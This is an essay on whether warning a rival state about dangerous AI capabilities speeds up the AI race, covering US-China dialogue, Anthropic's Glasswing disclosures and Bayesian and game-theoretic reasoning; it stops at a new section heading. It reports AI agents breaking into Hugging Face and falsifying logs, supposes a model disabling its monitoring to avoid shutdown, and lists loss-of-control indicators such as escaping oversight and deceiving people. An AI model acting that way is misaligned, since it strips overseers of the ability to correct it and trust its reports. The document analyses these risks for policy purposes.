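# Does Warning Rival States of Dangerous AI Capabilities Speed Up the Race?

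## What a capability warning is and why it might backfire

States that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) also share some of its dangers, so a state that discovers a new danger in its most advanced system has to decide whether to warn its rivals. If it does, they gain time to protect themselves. But they also learn about the sender, because a government can hardly describe what its system can do without admitting that it has the system.

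Suppose a laboratory is testing an unreleased model. The testers build a copy of a hospital's computer network, seal it off from the internet and give the model a one-line instruction to get in. Over a weekend, with no human help, the model finds a software flaw that nobody had reported, breaks in and takes control of the backup servers. The testers try again with copies of a bank's and a power company's networks and get the same result. Nobody has been harmed. The laboratory tells its government, whose officials expect a rival state's laboratories to have a similar model within a year. Should they tell the rival now?

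There are decent reasons to warn a rival. Its hospitals probably run much of the same software, and malicious code that spreads by itself can cross borders. A government that knows such attacks are possible may also be slower to blame the wrong country for one. But the rival would learn that somebody has built an automatic attacker, who built it, and roughly when. Its leaders might conclude from the message that they are a year behind in a new kind of weapon, whatever the sender meant by it. They might then order their own laboratories to hurry, which would bring the danger closer.

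### Warnings and incident notices

The weekend test is an example of a *capability crossing*, the point at which testers find that an AI system can do something that they or their government agreed in advance to call dangerous. Agreeing in advance matters because models improve with almost every version, and a government with no set threshold could call any improvement a crossing, or none of them. In the hospital case, the threshold might be "breaks into a defended network of realistic size without human help." A company can set such a threshold for itself. If two states set it together, the state receiving a warning would know what the other had measured, and would have some idea of what it meant if no warning came.

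A *capability warning* is a message in which one state tells another that a capability crossing has happened. A company's public announcement, such as the one Anthropic made about its Mythos model in 2026, can contain much of the same information, but it goes to the whole world at once.

An *incident notice*, by contrast, reports harm or an accident. Events in 2026 could have prompted such notices. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by the US broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A message about that breach from the US government to the Australian government would have been an incident notice.

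An incident notice describes what went wrong, while a capability warning describes what the sender can now do. The receiver can often check an incident notice by looking for the traces a breach leaves on somebody's machines. The hospital test took place inside the sender's laboratory, so a rival has only the sender's word for it.

The sender's incentives also differ. A government that reports an accident admits a failure, so it has reason to report late or leave out the worst parts. Reporting that it has crossed a capability threshold reveals a strength, so it may keep quiet to protect its lead or exaggerate to frighten the other side. After an accident report, the receiver can fix the vulnerability, shut out the agents and avoid retaliating for something that was not an attack, whereas a capability warning requires it to prepare for something that may never happen.

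Incident notices also reveal some information about a state's capabilities. Anyone who read that several hundred agents had broken into a company and doctored the logs learned a good deal about what OpenAI's models could do. But a duty to report incidents does not require a state to give capability warnings. The hospital test went as planned and hurt nobody, so a state that had promised to report only incidents could keep that test secret without breaking its word.

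### What it would mean for a warning to backfire

The *leader* is the state with the more capable AI, and it will usually send the warning. The *follower* is the state behind it, and it will usually receive the warning. The *gap* is the difference in capability between them, which people often state in months.

*Racing* can mean two things, and a warning can affect them differently. One is moving faster, with more chips, more staff and less time between training rounds. The other is taking less care over safety, as when a developer skips tests or safeguards to get ahead. Suppose a follower needs nine months to build a model as good as the leader's and three more to test it before putting it into use, or twelve in total. It could finish in nine months by skipping the tests, or by buying enough chips to build the model in six months and still testing it for three. The leader loses three months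 of its lead either way, but only skipping the tests puts an untested model into use.

A warning could increase both speed and safety. The follower's government might double its laboratories' budget because it fears falling behind, and also insist on more testing after hearing what the leader's model did in a weekend. Somebody who worries mainly about accidents could call that warning a success, but it would be a failure to somebody who thinks safety research everywhere needs more time.

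The follower's government can respond in at least five ways. It can prepare, by patching hospital software and putting its network defenders on alert. It can speed up its whole AI program. It can copy, by having its laboratories pursue the specific ability in the warning now that they know somebody has achieved it. A laboratory can do this by moving people off other projects, without working any faster overall. The government can disbelieve the warning, taking it for a bluff or an attempt to scare the country into restraint. Or it can slow down, because the danger looks real or because the leader has offered to slow down too.

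A large state may do several of these at once. Its health ministry might patch hospital systems while its army asks for a bigger computing budget and its intelligence service tells both that the sender is lying. The leader may also react to its own warning. If its generals assume that the follower will now speed up, they have a new argument for speeding up too.

A warning backfires if it makes one or both sides race harder than they would have without it. This is easy to misjudge because a follower in a serious contest is already trying to go fast, and it would probably have learned of the leader's progress sooner or later from spies, published research or the product itself. If the follower's spending jumps in the months after a warning, the warning may have caused the jump, or the follower may have already planned it.

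### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have published no agreement on capability warnings.

In May 2026, after President Donald Trump's state visit to China, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). The channel followed in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on it in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate in AI than to compete, and should work together to prevent its misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons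 to cooperate than compete* (2026).

The White House announced the result on Friday 25 September, while Beijing at first made no comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The term "super intelligence" covers AI in general, not only more advanced systems. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

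The next day, China published its own list of eight outcomes, reproduced in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Item seven is worded almost the same as the American version, except that it uses "AI" instead of the White House's "SI" and puts the next exchange in November rather than "by November". Like the American version, it provides for a channel "for AI incidents". The list ends with a separate commitment by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

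Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to his prepared remarks as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), a minor outlet, the Treasury released the remarks on 11 November, and they included neither a start date for the channel nor any detail on how officials would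 handle an alert.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that it was their third meeting of the year and that another was expected in Miami in December. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The fuller Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. Neither version mentions the channel or the dialogue.

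Washington had not yet published its own account of the meeting when Bloomberg reported on it in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, so the American side comes from interviews. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to set at least some minimal limits on superintelligence, but that when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that he told Fox News he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work on sensible rules together. Bessent was more specific on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers how AI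 is used in war and does not oblige either side to tell the other what its models can do.

None of these published texts covers capability crossings. The White House and Chinese texts both provide for a channel for "incidents", but neither defines the word. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. The experts VOA interviewed expected accidents and attacks to be the triggers. Read generously, "incident" could cover a model that does something alarming and unplanned during research, but it would be much harder to apply the word to the hospital test, where nothing unplanned happened.

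The dialogue's subject, "risks and benefits," is broader than the channel's, so a delegate could bring up a crossing if his government wanted him to. But the dialogue meets on a schedule, and its published terms don't require anyone to report anything. The exchange on testing that Bessent described comes closest to such reporting, since laboratories find crossings through testing. However, two governments can compare testing methods for years without sharing any results.

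There is also no public sign that the channel is open. By 21 November 2026, neither government had announced that the channel was operating, and no press report had described a message sent over it.

A capability warning between these two governments would also arrive while they are openly competing. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China, VOA reported. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United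 States is ahead but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. An official in Beijing who received an American message about a new cyber capability would know all of this, and would have to work out whether Washington was warning of a danger or pointing to its lead.

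## What the receiver can do with early warning

If a government believes a capability warning, it can prepare for the danger, whatever it also infers about the sender's lead. How much this helps depends mostly on how long its defenders need to prepare.

### Whether defenses can be ready in time

The *lead time* is the time between the warning and the first harmful use of the capability, whether by an attacker or by accident. If attackers will have the capability in twelve months, hospitals will be ready if they need nine months to protect themselves, but most will still be exposed when the attacks start if they need twenty.

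The warning also has to arrive sooner than the news would have. Suppose the hospitals would otherwise have read about the capability in the press five months later. A nine-month job begun then would end in month fourteen, two months too late, so they would need the warning to finish in time. A two-month job would end in month seven, which is soon enough even without the warning. If T is the lead time, D the time defenders need and w the warning's head start over the news, defenders finish in time only because of the warning when T − w < D ≤ T.

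The American AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which implies a lead time of about 8 to 14 months from the April announcement. This is only a forecast, from a company with a product to sell to defenders, but it fits the record. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, and that at least one group had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos through a vendor.

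To defend against a flaw, someone has to write a fix and then everyone affected has to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch. Installing the fix takes longer. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025 and found a median of 43 days before a flaw was fully patched, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. The two steps together take about eight weeks. Even on the shorter forecast, a typical organization facing one flaw would finish with six months to spare, so it would hardly need the warning.

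Early warning matters more to slow organizations, and there are many. The organizations Verizon studied had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) used data from the security company Qualys to show that 35% of cases of such flaws were still open after 28 days, and that 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix. Verizon gathered its data before Mythos appeared, as Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* points out. A hospital whose scanner runs on software that nobody updates any more will not find a patch in eight months or in fourteen, so it has to replace the scanner or disconnect it.

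### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model. It called the program Project Glasswing, and reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some that work in power, water and health care.

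Anthropic widened access again on 21 August, as described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers could now have the successor model scan their code without using it directly, and the company set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain.

The public record is best for open-source software, where fixes have also been slowest. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the company's totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published totals for 2 November.

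| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers released just under 100 fixes a month, while Anthropic's reports grew by about 640 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the 4,458 reports still open, while the lead time is 8 to 14 months. More reports are coming. Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws on its list in November and had said in October that checking them by hand was the bottleneck, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

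The four-year figure is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also removed duplicates from the November total, so the two dates are hard to compare exactly. Partners who repair their own code may be doing much better than volunteers, but the May update did not include a count of how many of the 10,000 flaws they had fixed.

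Outside critics are harsher. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain why the count is so far below 629. VulnCheck also noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers had comparable tools in April and the lead time for finding flaws was close to zero. The evidence for Mythos is better on exploiting flaws, which is a separate skill. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model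 to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

Defenders don't have to fix every flaw. Of the roughly 95,000 catalogued this year, only around 200 are on the US list of flaws under attack, according to the 13 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. But those rates come mostly from a time when writing an attack took an expert days or weeks, and attackers who can automate the work may use many more of the flaws.

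Attackers have already begun to automate part of this work. On 17 November Google described a system that, without human direction, compared website software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had repaired, and attacked sites that had not installed it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the changed lines of code tend to reveal the flaw. Even before that report, attackers had exploited one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in under ten hours, according to Digital Today. An organization that takes the median 43 days to patch would be exposed for about six weeks.

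A health ministry with eight months' notice should probably spend most of that time training hospitals to install updates within days, before thousands of them start arriving. It can also require multi-factor logins, safer default settings and complete activity logs. Anthropic recommends these measures because they help even if a patch doesn't arrive in time.

### Why a biological danger is harder

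Suppose instead the warning was that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that rivals would have similar models in the same 8 to 14 months. Covid-19 vaccines were among the fastest ever developed. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Western regulators first authorized a vaccine that December, about eleven months later. It took most of another year for half the world's population to receive a first dose. The whole process took more than 20 months, well over even the 14-month lead time.

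The vaccine makers also knew which virus they were fighting. A warning about a model's general ability would not identify a virus, so they could not start work on a vaccine. Governments would have to rely on measures that work against many diseases, such as stockpiling masks, keeping spare vaccine factories ready and making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Just Security makes the related point that Glasswing's approach suits cyber defense unusually well because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. Access to a model that can help someone make a virus would not by itself immunize people against it.

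To be useful here, a warning has to come earlier, perhaps when the leader's testers first expect a model to cross the threshold. The warning would then be about something the model cannot yet do, and some of these warnings will turn out to be wrong.

### Checking the receiver's own models

A follower's own models may pose the same danger without the follower knowing it, because testers mostly find what they look for. Suppose the leader reports that its model switched off its monitoring software when it expected to be shut down. The follower's engineers could run the same test on their own models within days. Even a short warning would be enough if it came before they released those models.

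Intelligence agencies already have a method for this kind of watching, called *indications and warning*. Analysts list what an enemy would have to do to prepare an attack, such as moving fuel and field hospitals to the border. They then watch for these steps and raise the alert as they appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to loss of control, in which an AI system goes so far beyond its authorized limits that its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results.

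The institute calls a behavior that could point toward loss of control an *indicator*, and a documented case of that behavior an *indication*. It proposes seven indicators: scheming to escape oversight, manipulating people, deceiving them, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar setting, and gradually drifting out of alignment as developers deploy successive versions. Analysts would then place the indications on a scale.

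| Level | What analysts have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in deployed systems, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
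| 5 | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm |

With a shared scale, the leader could report a particular indicator at a particular level, and the follower would know what to test for. The two governments would still have to agree on how to apply the scale. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs during a safety exercise. The exercise suggests level 1, but the concealment and the damage to an outside company both belong to level 4. The institute also says that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere, so reporting a jump from level 1 to level 3 would be more of a warning than reporting that an indicator had been seen.

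### Strange events and shared dangers

A government that finds an intruder in its power grid has to decide quickly who sent it, and may have little evidence. In the attacks that Google described, investigators found Russian-language comments in the server's software and signs that the operator was interested in French media and education sites, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. The comments may mean that a Russian speaker wrote or ran the system, but Google has not said who was behind it. An anxious French official could have taken the attacks for a Russian state operation.

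With an AI agent, it is also possible that nobody ordered the attack. An official who had been told months earlier that such agents could break into networks unprompted might ask the other government about the attack before retaliating. But if Washington has told Beijing that it owns such an agent, Beijing may suspect Washington first when its grid fails. Just Security expected China and Russia to fear this kind of American operation after Mythos. A warning is more likely to calm the receiver if the two governments keep talking afterward. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly.

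Containing some dangers also requires both governments to act. If a runaway program copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, American officials could shut down the copies in Virginia but not those in Guizhou. With early warning, each government could work out how to recognize such a program and which companies to call. If only one prepared, copies that survived in the other country could spread back to it.

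### What would work without telling a rival

Governments could get many of these benefits without sending a rival any message. When Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including users in China. The projects on its list include Linux, OpenSSL and nginx, which run on servers worldwide. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out how it handles such reports. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Glasswing partners can now pass findings to regulators, other security teams and the press.

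This route misses software that American companies have no reason to scan, such as a records system used only in Chinese hospitals. To protect such software, Chinese officials need to know that the new kind of attack is possible. They learned this in April from Anthropic's public announcement, so a private message from Washington would have added little to their defenses. It would have added more if a military laboratory had crossed the threshold and announced nothing.

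Developers can likewise publish a test for a dangerous behavior, and any laboratory in the world can then run it. If an attacker would learn something from the test, as with many biological tests, a private message has a clear advantage.

Governments must talk to each other, however, to prevent a mistaken retaliation or hunt down a runaway program. No vendor can assure Beijing that an intrusion was not an American attack. But a notice sent on the day of the incident would serve much of the same purpose as a capability warning sent months before, and it would reveal less.

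Private messages can also leak. The research firm Calif had agreed to keep two serious flaws, one in PHP and one in Java, quiet until fixes were ready, but word of both got out early within a two-month period, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (20 November 2026). In the Java case, the software's makers released fixes the same afternoon. A warning that passed through several ministries and a few hundred hospitals in a rival country would have many more readers. A government that included details of particular flaws would be wise to have fixes ready before sending the warning.

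## How much a warning adds to what the rival already knows

How much a warning speeds up a rival depends on what the rival already believed. If Chinese spies had copied an American laboratory's test results in March, a message from Washington describing those results in April would give Beijing little reason to change its plans.

### How far one message moves a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A government that is 80% sure of something puts the odds at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. To update, it multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

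odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American model can break into hospital networks by itself. Beijing thinks Washington would be ten times as likely to send this message if it were true as if it were false. If Beijing was 80% sure the model could do this before the message, its odds rise from 4:1 to 40:1, or about 98%. If it was 20% sure, its odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%. The same message adds about 18 percentage points to Beijing's confidence if it already suspected the truth and about 51 if it doubted it.

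A bigger change in belief doesn't always produce a bigger change in behavior. If Beijing would start a crash program once it was 90% sure, the message would trigger the program if Beijing was already 80% sure, but not if it was only 20% sure. If 50% were enough, Beijing would have started the program already at 80%, and the message would make a difference only if it was 20% sure.

The ratio of ten is also an assumption. False alarms would lower it, and so would any reason Washington had to send the message even if it were false. For example, an American official who only repeated Anthropic's April announcement to Beijing might have done so whether or not the announcement was true. The ratio would then have been close to one, and the message would have barely changed Beijing's beliefs.

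### What a rival can learn without a warning

Even without spies, a rival government can learn a good deal about another country's AI.

| Source | What a rival can learn | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | What a model does when the rival's own engineers test it | Abilities that safeguards block |
| System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models | Which dangers the developer tested for, and what it found | Results that the developer left out |
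| Benchmark results | How a model compares with others on standard tasks | Abilities that no benchmark covers |
| Published evaluations by outside testers | Whether the developer's claims hold up | Models that the testers never received |
| Hiring | Which problems a laboratory is working on | Whether the work succeeded |
| Chips and data centers | Roughly how large a model a laboratory could train | How well the laboratory uses its chips |
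| Leaks | Plans and results that the developer meant to hold back | Whatever didn't happen to leak |
| Espionage | Potentially anything on the laboratory's computers | Whatever the spies can't reach or don't understand |

Leaks can reveal a lot. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, the public first learned of Mythos because Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One of them, a draft announcement, described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of similar models that would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. Nolan's article appeared on 26 March, 12 days before the official announcement, and Anthropic confirmed to her that it was testing the model.

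A rival can learn less from testing a released model than it seems. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It has the same underlying model as Mythos, but it routes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A Chinese engineer who asked Fable 5 to attack a test network might have been measuring Opus 4.8 without realizing it.

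### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The abilities of unreleased models are much harder to learn about. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers usually use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic by 24 February, at least six weeks before the announcement.

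The *detection lag* is the time between a developer's advance and the rival's learning of it. For a rival that relied on the press, the lag for Mythos was at least 30 days, from internal use to the leak. The general public got a model of this class at least 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is publicly announced. The Mythos dates don't contradict him, because he counts from when the capability exists, which may be well before a company's staff start using the model.

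If the developer will announce a model anyway, these lags limit how much harm a warning can do. Suppose Beijing would have sped up after the April announcement. A warning on 24 February could have made it speed up six weeks sooner. Six weeks matters in a close race, but it is a much smaller effect than causing Beijing to speed up in the first place.

Rivals can learn much more from a warning about a model that is never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8%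 on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have held the model back partly out of worry that it would accelerate others, though he lists other plausible reasons.

A rival who read those scores would know that Anthropic had a better research assistant than the one it was selling, but not whether Model 2 could take over a hospital's backup servers. The scores were also a month out of date, since the report covered events only up to 15 July.

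Rivals may get more of this information in future. Laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, call for developers to report on the risks of using models internally. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format for these reports, in which developers would give some details about insider threats to regulators in confidence. A rival government could read whatever developers published, but a secret military laboratory might publish nothing.

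### How hard it is to watch a rival's laboratories

A government can learn about a secret project only from indirect signs or spies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that both are unreliable. The article responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. The threat works only if each state can tell how close the other is.

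Chips and data centers are the easiest signs to watch, but they reveal little about improvements in algorithms, which can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Observers can also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might wrongly conclude that China was surging ahead.

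Progress can also come in bursts, perhaps too fast for an intelligence service to collect and interpret reports on it. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, so a spy agency has many places to watch. A state may spread false information to look weaker than it is.

For these reasons, a rival can learn more from a warning, but what it learns need not be frightening. A government that can't see into a rival's laboratories may imagine something worse than what they have built. If Beijing feared that an American model could shut down China's whole power grid, a believable report that the model had broken into three test networks might be reassuring.

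China can probably learn about American AI capabilities more easily than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. According to AI Frontiers, security at American laboratories is lax, and Chinese laboratories, which have close ties to their government, are likely to be much harder to infiltrate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that American data centers also depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise. This doesn't prove that Chinese spies have read any laboratory's test results. The United States also has an advantage, since leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to run. But for unreleased models, China would probably learn less from an American warning than the United States would from a Chinese one.

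### Whether rivals race as hard as they can anyway

Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make rivals race harder. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In the AI Futures Project post, he writes that he now thinks rivals will be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out about an American AGI project even if the American public hears nothing, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If he is right, openness would do little to speed up the race, and it would let many more people check whether the system is safe.

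According to this argument, Beijing already knows about the capability and is already going at full speed. Either claim, if true, would be enough by itself, because Beijing would learn nothing from a warning in the first case and couldn't go any faster in the second.

The claim about effort is probably too strong. A country may be using every advanced chip it has and still be able to build more power plants, move money from other programs or cut back on safety tests. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Delaying a release is different from slowing research, but it suggests that even leading companies don't always go as fast as they can. Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will keep it secret partly because they fear competitors would race harder if they knew. If he is right,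 the people who know the race best will disagree with him about whether competitors could speed up.

The claim about knowledge is more convincing, at least for states with good spies. One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. A small developer may not learn that something is possible until somebody announces it, and may then use the announcement to raise money. This concern applies mainly to public announcements, because a private message to Beijing would not reach a start-up in Paris unless it leaked. But Beijing could pass the message on to Chinese companies that never see intelligence reports.

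Another reader thought that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is happening, while others can dismiss it as hype until a more credible source confirms it. The same may be true inside a government. Suppose China's intelligence analysts are 80% sure that an American model has crossed a threshold, and its finance officials are 20% sure. A warning with a likelihood ratio of ten would raise the analysts to 98% and the finance officials to 71%. The analysts would have learned little, but if the finance officials had been blocking a larger computing budget, they might now approve it. A warning could therefore change what Beijing does even if its analysts already knew.

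### What silence tells a rival

Once a rival expects a state to send warnings, the state's silence becomes evidence too. Suppose first that Washington rarely warns anyone, sending a message after 10% of real crossings and 1% of the time when there has been no crossing. A message has a likelihood ratio of ten, as before, but silence is only weak evidence. A rival that was 80% sure of a crossing and heard nothing would still be about 78% sure.

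Now suppose Washington has promised to warn, and sends a message after 90% of real crossings and 9% of the time when there has been none. The likelihood ratio of a message is still ten, but silence now lowers the same rival's estimate that a crossing has happened from 80% to about 31%. The promise makes silence reassuring, which is useful as long as Washington keeps its word but puts the rival in danger otherwise.

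Economists have a stronger argument, called *unravelling*, that silence ends up revealing everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose five companies have secret models of quality 1 to 5, and each wants investors to think well of its model. If nobody publishes test results, investors assume that every model is average, a 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. Investors then know that the silent companies have a 1, 2 or 3, and assume a 2, so the company with the 3 publishes. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the company with the 2 publishes as well. Only the company with the 1 stays silent, and investors can infer its model's quality from that.

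What silence reveals depends on what the audience expected to hear. In *No news is good news*, a model of companies that face lawsuits, silence counts against a company when the market expects it to disclose good news, and in its favor when the market expects bad news. In 1942 a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He had expected papers, so he took their absence as a sign of secret work. If two states had promised to warn each other, silence would suggest that neither had crossed a threshold.

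For unravelling to work, the sender has to know how good its model is and be able to prove it without losing anything, and the audience has to know that the sender knows. AI developers may not meet even the first condition. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. A government may know even less if the company hasn't told it about the model. Proving it also puts the sender's secrets at risk, since a convincing demonstration could reveal how the model works.

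The sender may also not know what its audience wants to hear, an exception that *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. Washington can't be sure whether proof of a dangerous model would make Beijing more careful or more hurried, so it might prefer to say nothing.

Real audiences don't always draw the conclusion the theory predicts, either. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers sent 12,301 job applications and varied what each disclosed about the applicant's degree class. The results did not support the theory's prediction that employers would assume the worst about applicants who left it out. Intelligence analysts may be more suspicious than employers, though they also have much less information.

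The companies in the example all wanted to look strong, whereas a state that fears provoking its rival may want to look weak. A state can prove that it has a dangerous model by demonstrating it, but it can't demonstrate that none of its laboratories has one. A state without such a model can therefore only stay silent, which a state hiding one can also do.

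## How learning the size of the gap changes a race

Suppose Beijing believes an American warning and now has a better idea of how far behind it is. It might cut back on safety to catch up, or it might decide that it can't and stop trying. Game theorists have modelled this choice, and their answer depends on how wide the gap is and how much a small lead is worth. In their main models, a state can race only by giving up safety, not by spending more to go faster.

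### A race in which safety costs performance

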